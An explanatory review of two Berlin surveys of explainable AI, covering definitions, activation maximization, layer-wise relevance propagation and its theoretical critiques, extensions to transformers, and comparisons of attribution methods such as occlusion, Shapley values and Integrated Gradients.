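# Two Berlin reviews of explainable AI: Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) and Samek et al. (2021)

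## The two reviews and the terms they define

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to show people why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. The field developed around deep neural networks, which can match human accuracy on some tasks but are too complicated to understand by reading their parameters. Two surveys by overlapping groups of Berlin researchers tried to organize the field. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) defines the main terms and gives a tutorial on a few techniques. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) covers more methods, compares several of them experimentally and adds advice for practitioners.

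### What there is to explain

Both reviews treat a trained network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns a score f(x). The features might be the pixel values of a photograph or a patient's blood pressure and age. The score measures the evidence for one class, such as "boat". A classifier with many classes has one such function for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

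The computation runs through a sequence of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. Most of the theory in the two reviews concerns ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). A ReLU neuron multiplies each incoming value a_j by a weight w_jk, adds up the products and a constant b_k called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1 and no bias, the output is max(0, 3 − 1) = 2. With the inputs swapped, the total is −0.5, so the output is 0.

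Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. It relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast an output changes with each quantity it depends on. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. Explanation methods often use the slopes with respect to the input features. For the neuron above, these slopes are 1.5 and −1 at the first pair of inputs and both zero at the swapped pair, where the neuron is off.

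Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on test examples not used in training. But test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its quirks. Suppose nine in ten of the horse photographs in a collection carry a photographer's copyright tag and no other photographs do. A network that detects only the tag will find nine in ten of the test horses, but it will miss every horse in new photographs that lack the tag. Something close to this happened with a winning entry in a well-known image recognition contest. Montavon and colleagues open with the same concern. They say that high accuracy should come from a proper representation of the problem, and that in medicine or self-driving cars someone has to check that it does.

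### From a conference tutorial to a journal review

The 2018 paper began as a tutorial at ICASSP 2017, a signal processing conference. Its preprint, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, was posted on arXiv on 24 June 2017. *Digital Signal Processing* published the final version online that October and in print in February 2018 (volume 73, pages 1–15). The second review appeared as a preprint in March 2020 under the title *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), with "transparent deep neural networks" in the subtitle. The title was changed to refer to explaining deep neural networks when *Proceedings of the IEEE* published the review in 2021 (volume 109, number 3, pages 247–278).

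Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller worked at the Technische Universität Berlin, and Wojciech Samek at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, also in Berlin. Müller also held posts at Korea University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Christopher Anders joined them for the second review. The 2021 version of that review lists BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, among its affiliations, but the March 2020 preprint does not. The 2017 acknowledgments name the Berlin Big Data Center instead. A biographical note from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also connects Samek with that centre and lists Samek as an editorial board member of *Digital Signal Processing*.

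The authors had a stake in what they reviewed, since they helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score back through the layers to the input. The second part of the 2018 tutorial is about LRP. They warn that the tutorial is "naturally somewhat biased" towards their own view, and in the later review they admit to a "slightly biased point of view".

### Interpretation and explanation

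Researchers had used "understanding", "interpreting" and "explaining" in several senses, so Montavon and colleagues began by defining the last two. An interpretation is "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". An explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that "have contributed for ...". The decision can be a classification or a regression (the prediction of a number). In practice, an explanation gives each input feature a relevance score, which is positive if the feature contributed and zero if it did not.

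A network might have an output neuron for "boat". The neuron is abstract because nobody can look at it. An interpretation would be a picture that represents what the neuron responds to. An explanation is about one particular photograph. In Montavon and colleagues' example, it is a heatmap of the relevance scores laid over the photograph, with the boats in red and most of the background blank.

People can also understand a sequence of words, so highlighted words in a film review can explain why a classifier rated it negative.

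A word embedding replaces each word with a vector of, say, 300 numbers, arranged so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. No one knows what the 41st number in the vector for "harbour" means, so relevance scores for the 300 coordinates are not an explanation in the 2018 sense, even if every score is correct. The sum of those scores, assigned to the word "harbour" itself, is part of an explanation in that sense.

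Whether a domain is interpretable also depends on the person interpreting it. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. Everyone understands "cement" and "water", but "blast furnace slag" may mean something only to an expert. The example also differs from the 2018 description in that its scores can be positive or negative. Low cement content and low age count towards a prediction of weak concrete, while a large quantity of slag counts against it.

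### Building a prototype

The method behind "interpretation" is activation maximization. It searches for an input that makes the network respond as strongly as possible to a chosen class ω, by changing the input in small steps along the gradient. The result is a prototype of the class. In its simplest form the search maximizes

log p(ω|x) − λ‖x‖²

over all inputs x. Here p(ω|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features (an L2 penalty), and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

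A toy case with one feature, where p(ω|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), shows what the penalty does. The probability keeps rising with x, so without a penalty the search never ends. With λ = 0.1 it stops at about x = 1.18, where the probability is 0.76. With λ = 0.01 it stops at about x = 2.82, where the probability is 0.94. For photographs, the penalty yields mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The network responds strongly to these images, but they can lack any recognisable object.

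To get more natural prototypes, Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with an "expert", a second model p(x) of how likely an input is to occur in the data at all:

log p(ω|x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x|ω) plus a term that does not depend on x, so if both models are accurate, the prototype is the most likely input for the class. Their example of an expert is a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network whose log-probability adds terms learned from the data to the earlier L2 penalty.

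Good density models are hard to train, and there is a way round them. A generative adversarial network contains a decoder g, which turns a short random code z into a realistic input. The search can then run over codes:

log p(ω|g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

The decoder turns the best code z* into the prototype g(z*). When the codes follow a normal distribution, the penalty favours probable codes. Probable codes do not always decode to probable inputs, so searching over codes only approximates the search with an expert.

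Montavon and colleagues tried all three on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a three-layer classifier. The plain version penalized distance from the average image of the digit, the second used the Boltzmann machine, and the third used a two-layer decoder with a penalty on distance from the average code. Only the Boltzmann machine and the decoder gave sharp, realistic digits, judged by eye rather than by a score for realism. The classifier was fully certain about every prototype, blurry or sharp, which suggests that the sharpness came from the Boltzmann machine or the decoder.

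The choice of expert matters when the aim is to catch a network's mistakes. Suppose a faulty network gives its highest "boat" probability to a meaningless pattern of blue stripes. Someone checking the network needs to see those stripes. An overfitted expert gives very high probability to its training pictures and almost none to anything else, so its log p(x) for the stripes is extremely negative and outweighs the classifier's contribution. The search then returns something resembling a training picture, and the fault stays hidden. Montavon and colleagues recommend a slightly underfitted expert here, such as one that only favours natural colours. Someone who already trusts the network and wants to learn about the class should instead bring the expert as close as possible to the true distribution of the data. A realistic-looking prototype is therefore weak evidence about a network until one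 knows which expert helped to produce it.

Used with care, the method can reveal what a neuron responds to. Samek and colleagues recount that preferred images for the class "dumbbell" contained a dumbbell, but always with an arm attached, because the output neuron also responded to arms.

### From whole classes to single decisions

A prototype is a global result, since it describes a class as a whole. If the class is varied, one picture may not be enough, and several prototypes can do better. The search can also be kept near a particular input x₀ by penalizing distance from it, but as the penalty grows, the prototype moves towards x₀ until the search just returns x₀. Montavon and colleagues conclude that one should instead ask which features of x₀ make it an example of the class. This question is local, and its answer is what the 2018 review calls an explanation. Samek and colleagues add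 that a prototype is of little use for a case near the boundary between two classes, where people most want reasons. Most of each review is about local explanation.

Both reviews also concentrate on post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training. The alternative is a self-explainable model, whose structure lets people see from the start how it makes decisions. The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is the sum of each feature's contribution. Some neural networks end with a similar sum.

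The 2018 tutorial is also limited to functional understanding, which means characterizing how outputs depend on inputs. Montavon and colleagues set aside "mechanistic or algorithmic understanding", the study of what happens inside the network and what its internal representations stand for. This distinction depends on a method's aim, not its tools. LRP uses every weight and activation in the network, but it is functional because it explains the output in terms of input features.

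### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for decisions about parole or medical treatment, people should build interpretable models instead of relying on post-hoc explanations of black-box models.

Rudin rejects the usual excuse for black-box models, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. On tabular data with meaningful features, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age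 and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

Rudin also holds that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions can misrepresent how the model makes them. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions of a model that does not use race.

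Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin prints a photograph of a husky with heatmaps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is weaker against the Berlin methods because she has in mind a separate model that imitates the black box. Local surrogates, one of the families that Samek and colleagues review, fit that description. A gradient or an LRP heatmap is instead computed using the network's own weights, so it can leave out a great deal without being false. Rudin's flute example is harder to answer, and Samek and colleagues concede much of the point. They write that explanations are summaries, and that a wrong strategy and a correct one may lead to the same explanation.

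The 2018 tutorial predates Rudin's paper, so the replies are in the 2021 review. The first is that black boxes already exist, and a self-explainable substitute could explain one only by matching it on every input, and on every small change to every input, while keeping its own simple structure. This seems right, and an auditor who has to examine a system already in use cannot choose a different one. The second reply is that built-in structure comes "at the possible expense of prediction accuracy or runtime efficiency". Samek and colleagues don't measure that expense, and they call it only "possible". But their examples are mostly images and signals, while Rudin's best evidence comes from tables. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that some forms of it don't reduce accuracy. The two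 sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Samek and colleagues even name self-explainable models as a possible route to optimal explanations, because people can extract the reasons from them unambiguously.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "interpretable". Rudin calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about the domain, such as that a risk can only rise with age. A picture made after training cannot give a model that property. Montavon and colleagues, by contrast, interpret ordinary networks after training. Zachary Lipton, another influential writer on the subject, used "transparency" for understanding how a model works and "post hoc interpretability" for what people extract from a finished model. Rudin's interpretable models are close to Lipton's transparent ones.

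### Who took up the definitions

In October 2026, Korea University's record of Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) listed 1,800 citations in Web of Science and 2,281 in Scopus. These counts don't distinguish papers that adopted its definitions from papers that cited it as a reference for LRP.

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) quote both definitions word for word in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, but object to the one for explanation. They argue that a set of relevant features explains something only with the help of domain knowledge and a purpose, and that an algorithm alone usually supplies neither. "Why this decision?" and "why a different decision for this very similar case?" call for different answers, even when the network and the input are the same. They also discuss LRP scores and heatmaps mainly under "interpretability", as raw material that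 a scientist turns into an explanation, whereas Montavon and colleagues would already call a heatmap an explanation.

The Berlin group did not follow it strictly either. In the 2021 review, "human interpretability" means how easily a person can understand an explanation.

Recent surveys define these terms differently. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, observe that some researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Researchers who distinguish them traditionally use interpretability to mean how far a human can follow a model's inner workings without further processing, and explainability to mean applying secondary methods to a model too complex for that. This usage is closer to Rudin's than to the 2018 definitions. For language models, Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish "local explainability", which concerns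 particular predictions, from "mechanistic interpretability", which concerns the internal computation. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, treat explainability as the general category, which includes both mechanistic interpretability and methods that probe a model's internal representations.

Neither survey divides the field into concepts to interpret and decisions to explain, though two surveys are a small sample. "Explanation" still means roughly the same thing, an account of why a model made a particular decision. But "interpretability", in the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", now refers to the study of models' inner workings, which Montavon and colleagues left out of their tutorial.

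## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The relevance scores in an explanation could measure different things. If a network scores photographs for the presence of a car, a pixel's relevance could mean how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, or how much of the current score the pixel accounts for. Most of the technical content of *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* depends on distinguishing these two measures.

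### Sensitivity and decomposition

Sensitivity analysis scores a feature by the square of its slope:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

The method takes little compute, and scientists have used it in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling. But its scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to f(x), so they divide up how the function varies near x. In the 2018 review's example, the scores address the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?"

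A linear example shows how sensitivity to a feature differs from that feature's contribution to the score. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0, 5), the squared slopes are 9 and 1, so sensitivity analysis ranks the first feature far above the second. But the first feature is 0 at this input, so the whole score of 5 comes from the second.

Decomposition divides up the score itself. The simplest version uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a reference point x̃. If x̃ is a root point, so that f(x̃) = 0, then

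f(x) = Σ_i R_i + higher-order terms, with R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a good root point with a photograph of a building. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred, so x − x̃ contains only the building. Such a point is hard to find, and Samek and colleagues warn that a search can end at an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but gets a very different score.

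ReLU networks without biases offer a shortcut. Doubling every input doubles the output, so shrinking x towards zero takes the output to zero without any neuron switching on or off. A root point right beside the origin therefore works, the higher-order terms vanish, and the scores become gradient times input:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · x_i

A feature scores highly only if it is present and the network reacts to it. Because the scores add up to f(x), people can pool them. For example, they can add the scores of a pixel's three colour channels, or compare the total inside a box around an object with the total for the background.

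The method's weakness is that it still relies on slopes at a single point. Samek and colleagues fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The slopes of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did, so an explanation made from them is noisy too.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is f(x). Each neuron k then passes its relevance R_k down to the neurons that feed it. If R_{j←k} is the share that goes to neuron j, the shares obey

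Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k and R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

No relevance disappears on the way, so every layer's total equals f(x). Both reviews compare this to current flowing through an electrical circuit.

Conservation alone settles very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out that one could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve it. The propagation rule, which sets the shares, does the real work. The 2018 review concentrates on the αβ-rule:

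R_j = Σ_k ( α · a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk − β · a_j w⁻_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁻_jk ) R_k

Here w⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, w⁻ does the same for the negative weights, and the parameters must satisfy α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Inputs that excited the neuron receive positive relevance, and inputs that inhibited it receive negative relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0 the inhibiting inputs get nothing. This is LRP-α1β0:

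R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk ) R_k

The 2021 review features the γ-rule instead:

R_j = Σ_k ( a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_{0,j} a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) ) R_k

The sum Σ_{0,j} includes the bias as an extra input whose activation is fixed at 1. The parameter γ sets how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. At γ = 0 the rule becomes LRP-0, which shares relevance in proportion to contributions. As γ grows, the rule approaches α1β0 for a neuron without a bias.

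The ReLU neuron from the first section had inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1, and output 2, so its inputs contributed 3 and −1. If its relevance is also 2, the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2 | 0 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 4 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 2.

In a ReLU network without biases, applying LRP-0 at every layer gives the same result as gradient times input. LRP therefore gives a different result in such a network only when its rule treats positive and negative contributions differently. Samek and colleagues describe the effect of this different treatment as smoothing. In ordinary backpropagation, each ReLU neuron multiplies the gradient signal by a factor that jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron switches on. Under the γ-rule, the corresponding factor rises gradually from 0.

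### The maximum of two numbers

The 2018 review compares the methods on f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs, written as a two-layer ReLU network:

f(x) = max(0, 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃)

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At the input (3, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The output's slopes with respect to the two inputs are 1 and 0, so the squared gradient is (1, 0) and gradient times input is (3, 0).

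LRP-α1β0 first divides the output of 3 among the hidden neurons in proportion to their contributions, which gives 1, 0 and 2. Only x₁ has a positive weight into h₁, so x₁ receives all of that neuron's 1. Both inputs have positive weights into h₃, so its 2 is split between them in the ratio 3 to 1, as 1.5 and 0.5. The result is (2.5, 0.5), which adds up to 3.

Now hold x₁ at 3 and raise x₂ until it overtakes x₁:

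| Input | Output | Squared gradient | Gradient × input | LRP-α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 2.9) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1.55, 1.45) |
| (3, 3.1) | 3.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 3.1) | (1.5, 1.6) |

Between the last two rows the output rises by only 0.1, but the two gradient methods move the whole attribution from x₁ to x₂. The LRP scores change very little. They are (x₁ − x₂/2, x₂/2) on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and (x₁/2, x₂ − x₁/2) on the other, and the two formulas agree on the line, so the scores are continuous there. The 2018 review uses continuity as one of its tests of a good explanation.

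A drawback of this smoothness is that x₂ gets a credit of 0.5 at (3, 1), which is odd because the maximum would still be 3 if x₂ were zero. The credit comes through h₃, which is a feature of this particular network and not of the function max.

### Where the α1β0 rule comes from

LRP's inventors had chosen its rules mainly by heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues then proposed a justification called deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron instead of one expansion to the whole network. The α1β0 rule can be derived this way.

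Take a ReLU neuron k whose bias b_k is zero or negative, and suppose that its relevance is R_k = a_k c_k, where c_k is a positive constant. The relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the inputs:

R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk c_k + b_k c_k)

To find a root point, shrink all the inputs that have positive weights by the same proportion and leave the others alone. If those inputs reach zero, only negative or zero terms remain, so R_k must hit zero somewhere along the way. This is why the bias may not be positive. Let t be the fraction removed when R_k first reaches zero. An input with a positive weight has moved by t·a_j, so its first-order term is c_k w_jk t a_j. The other inputs have not moved, so their terms are zero. The terms must add up to R_k, which fixes t and gives

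R_{j←k} = ( a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk ) R_k

For the neuron with inputs (2, 1) and weights (1.5, −1), the root is (2/3, 1). The root differs from the inputs only in the first value, so the first input receives all the relevance.

Repeating the step one layer down requires R_j to have the form a_j c_j too, with c_j constant. The factor c_j does depend on a_j, but the 2018 review calls it approximately constant because that dependence is "diluted by two nested sums". In the max network, the factor for the hidden neurons is exactly 0.5, so the derivation holds. But if x₁ were a neuron with more layers below it, its factor would be 1 − x₂/(2x₁) whenever x₁ > x₂, which is 0.83 at (3, 1) and 0.52 at (3, 2.9).

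Other kinds of input need other root points. For inputs that can be any real number, the nearest root gives shares proportional to the squared weights w_ij². For pixels whose values range from l_i ≤ 0 to h_i ≥ 0, the shares are proportional to x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues tested these input rules on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. A Taylor expansion of the whole function lost a large part of the score. The deep Taylor rules conserved the score but produced blurrier heatmaps. Because the network had only one hidden layer, the experiment did not test the assumption of a nearly constant factor.

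### The objection of Sixt and Landgraf

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) investigated why heatmaps from the α1β0 rule can ignore a network's later layers. They concluded that the theory behind the rule barely constrains the explanation.

The max network shows how much depends on the root point. At (3, 1), neuron h₁ computes x₁ − x₂ and has a relevance of 1. Every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root. Suppose one keeps the treatment of h₃ and changes only the root for h₁:

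| Root for h₁ | Relevance of (x₁, x₂) | Equivalent choice for h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 0) | LRP-0 |
| (1, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | LRP-α1β0 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 1) | nearest root (w²) |
| (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | lowering only the inhibiting input's contribution |

All four roots are non-negative, and all four explanations add up to 3.

Sixt and Landgraf proved that, for deep ReLU networks, the recursive expansion reduces to a form of gradient times input, the method it was meant to improve on, if the root points stay constant under small changes to a layer's input. They also proved that if the root points move with the input, as they do for α1β0, the rate at which they move enters the formula for the layer below. The theory puts no limit on that rate, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

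They also showed that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that some path connects the two without the slopes changing. They tested rules against this requirement on a small untrained network with three layers, using 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tried produced some roots where the slopes differed from those at the input. This refutes a general guarantee that the rules meet the requirement, but it does not show how often they fail in trained networks.

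The Berlin group does not seem to have published a direct reply. The table above respects the domain of the inputs, conservation and positivity, so it would not be enough for a defender to say that the domain rules out some roots, or that the 2015 paper acknowledged from the start that conservation and positivity allow more than one heatmap. The single-neuron derivation is still a reason to try α1β0, but evidence that the rule's heatmaps reflect what a deep network does has to come from tests.

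### Which network and which rule

The 2018 advice begins with the network, and much of it follows from the derivation:

- Use few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. Train those layers with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.
- Prefer sum-pooling or average-pooling to max-pooling when combining neighbouring activations.
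- Keep biases at zero or below during training.
- Start with the deep Taylor rules: α1β0 in the hidden layers, and the pixel rule or the w² rule at the input.
- If the heatmaps are too diffuse, or evidence against the prediction matters, use α2β1 in the hidden layers.
- If that fails, try more rules and choose among them by pixel-flipping, which removes the most relevant features first and records how fast the score falls.

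The 2018 review suggests that people without a suitable network train one, which is awkward advice for a post-hoc method. The choice of rule also varied between networks. The α2β1 rule worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

By 2021, Samek and colleagues no longer recommended one rule for all the hidden layers. They suggested the γ-rule for the lower convolutional layers, where its robustness helps most, and LRP-0 or LRP-ε for other layers. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator of LRP-0 to keep it away from zero. The γ-rule's formula also allows positive biases, although a bias then keeps some of the relevance. Sixt and Landgraf complain that the reasons given for such mixtures are vague and leave the choice to the user. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but matching the rule to the layer is sensible engineering if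 someone then tests the result.

### From pixels to concepts

A heatmap can show that a classifier used a bird's head without showing whether the eye's colour or its shape mattered. Rudin made a similar complaint about heatmaps in general. The 2018 review mentioned a partial remedy, which is to keep only the relevance that passes through a chosen neuron.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, turned this into a method. They run LRP but let relevance through only one channel of a hidden layer. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. This gives a heatmap for that channel alone, and the sum of its scores measures how much the channel contributed to the prediction. To find out what the channel detects, they collect the images in which it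 was most relevant to a prediction. Earlier work collected the images that activated the channel most, but a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The channel heatmaps separated a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from "dots" on the body, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The researchers chose these names after looking at the example images, so the naming depends on human judgement.

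### LRP for transformers

The rules above assume that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, violate this assumption. An attention head computes a new vector for each token (a word or part of a word) as a weighted sum of token vectors, y_j = Σ_i x_i p_ij, but the weights p_ij depend on the tokens. Transformers also contain LayerNorm, which divides activations by their standard deviation.

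*XAI for Transformers* (2022), by Ali, Schnake and colleagues including Montavon and Müller, showed that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in both attention and LayerNorm. The loss is worse in LayerNorm, where the share of relevance that survives is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), with Var the variance of the activations and ε a small constant. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth is left. Doubling all the inputs hardly changes the output, so gradient times input assigns them almost no total contribution. The paper's remedy is to treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants and then compute gradient times input. This is easy to program, but it gives no relevance to the computation that produced the attention weights.

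Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for that computation. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the relevance. LayerNorm passes its relevance through unchanged. For the softmax, the function that turns raw scores x_i into attention weights s_i, the rule is

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

where R′ is the relevance of the weights. Some relevance stays behind here, because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. The authors, who include Samek, still derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, and they assume a constant reference point for simplicity.

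They measured faithfulness by removing the most relevant tokens first, then the least relevant first, and taking the area between the two curves. On Wikipedia text with the LLaMA 2-7b language model, AttnLRP scored 10.93, against 7.85 for the method of Ali and colleagues. On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the older method 2.53. The older method rose to 6.06 once it also used the γ-rule, so nearly all the gain on images came from that rule rather than the new treatment of attention.

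AttnLRP also scores hidden neurons. In the small language model Phi-1.5, it scored a neuron associated with cold places as relevant to the prediction that ice bears live in the "Arctic". When the researchers switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model predicted that the bears live in a candy store. Such work comes close to the mechanistic understanding that the 2018 tutorial left out.

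Later work fills gaps in these rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigns relevance to token positions, which earlier versions for transformers had ignored, violating conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that software already records for computing gradients, so LRP need not be rewritten for each architecture. *HiLRP* (2026) covers vision transformers that progressively merge image patches. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the scores automatically, while a model is running, to reduce false statements.

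The more basic problem is that LRP's answer can depend on how a network carries out a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 · 3) · 4, AttnLRP's halving rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), the rule assigns them 12, 6 and 6. The same problem arises with the max function, which a network can also compute as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. For the inputs (3, 1), LRP-α1β0 then gives (2, 1) instead of (2.5, 0.5).

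You et al. compared both transformer methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. On film reviews classified by the language model BERT, the simpler method of Ali and colleagues agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, whereas AttnLRP ranked higher in the AttnLRP experiments. Leave-one-out is not a neutral standard either. It gives each factor in the product a score of 24, for a total of 72, while the output is 24. No method that conserves relevance could reproduce these scores, though such a method could still rank features in the same order.

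## Four families of methods and how to judge them

LRP is one of several ways to divide a prediction among its inputs. Samek and colleagues sort post-hoc methods into four families, relate them to each other mathematically and compare three of them on image classifiers.

### The four families

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, the main example in the 2021 review, samples points ξ from a distribution p_x around the input x and finds the linear model v that best matches the network's scores there:

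min_v ∫ (f(ξ) − v·ξ)² dp_x(ξ)

The relevance scores are R_i = v_i x_i. LIME uses only the network's outputs, so it avoids some of the trouble with noisy gradients.

Occlusion computes leave-one-out scores, either for single features or for patches of an image:

R_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

"Removing" a patch usually means painting it grey. The grey square can itself affect the network's output, so some researchers use a generative model to fill the gap instead.

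Occlusion has trouble with features that back each other up. Suppose a network recognizes a car if it sees either headlight. Removing one headlight changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, extend occlusion to every combination of features:

φ_i = Σ_S α_S · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with α_S = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value is also the average amount by which feature i raises the score when the features are added one at a time in random order. Each headlight now gets half the credit. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four of these axioms: they add up to the total, they treat interchangeable features equally, they are linear in v, and they give zero to a feature that never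 changes anything. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are already 524,288 sets to try for each feature, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP sample a few of them.

Methods in the third family average gradients. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a root point x̃ to the input and averages the slopes on the way:

R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

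These scores add up to f(x). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

LRP is the fourth family. Its smoothing takes place inside the network, so it needs only one backward pass.

### Where the methods agree

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LRP-0 and Shapley values all give the attributions (6, −4) for f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (3, 4), where the score is 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score to −4, so occlusion gives the first feature 6. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score to 6, so the second feature gets −4. The slopes are 2 and −1 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients from zero gives 3 · 2 = 6 and 4 · (−1) = −4. LRP-0 gives each feature its contribution to the score, again 6 and −4. For Shapley values with a zero baseline, adding x₁ raises the score by 6 whether it is added first (from 0 to 6) or second (from −4 to 2), and adding x₂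 always lowers the score by 4.

Samek and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for every linear model without a constant term. They also tabulate what is left of it in other models. If the function is a sum of separate nonlinear functions, one for each feature, occlusion still gives the Shapley values. For deep ReLU networks without biases, they list these matches:

| Method | Shapley values | Taylor expansion | Deep Taylor decomposition |
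|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | – | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | – | yes | – |
| LRP-0 | – | yes | yes |
| LRP-γ and LRP-ε | – | – | yes |

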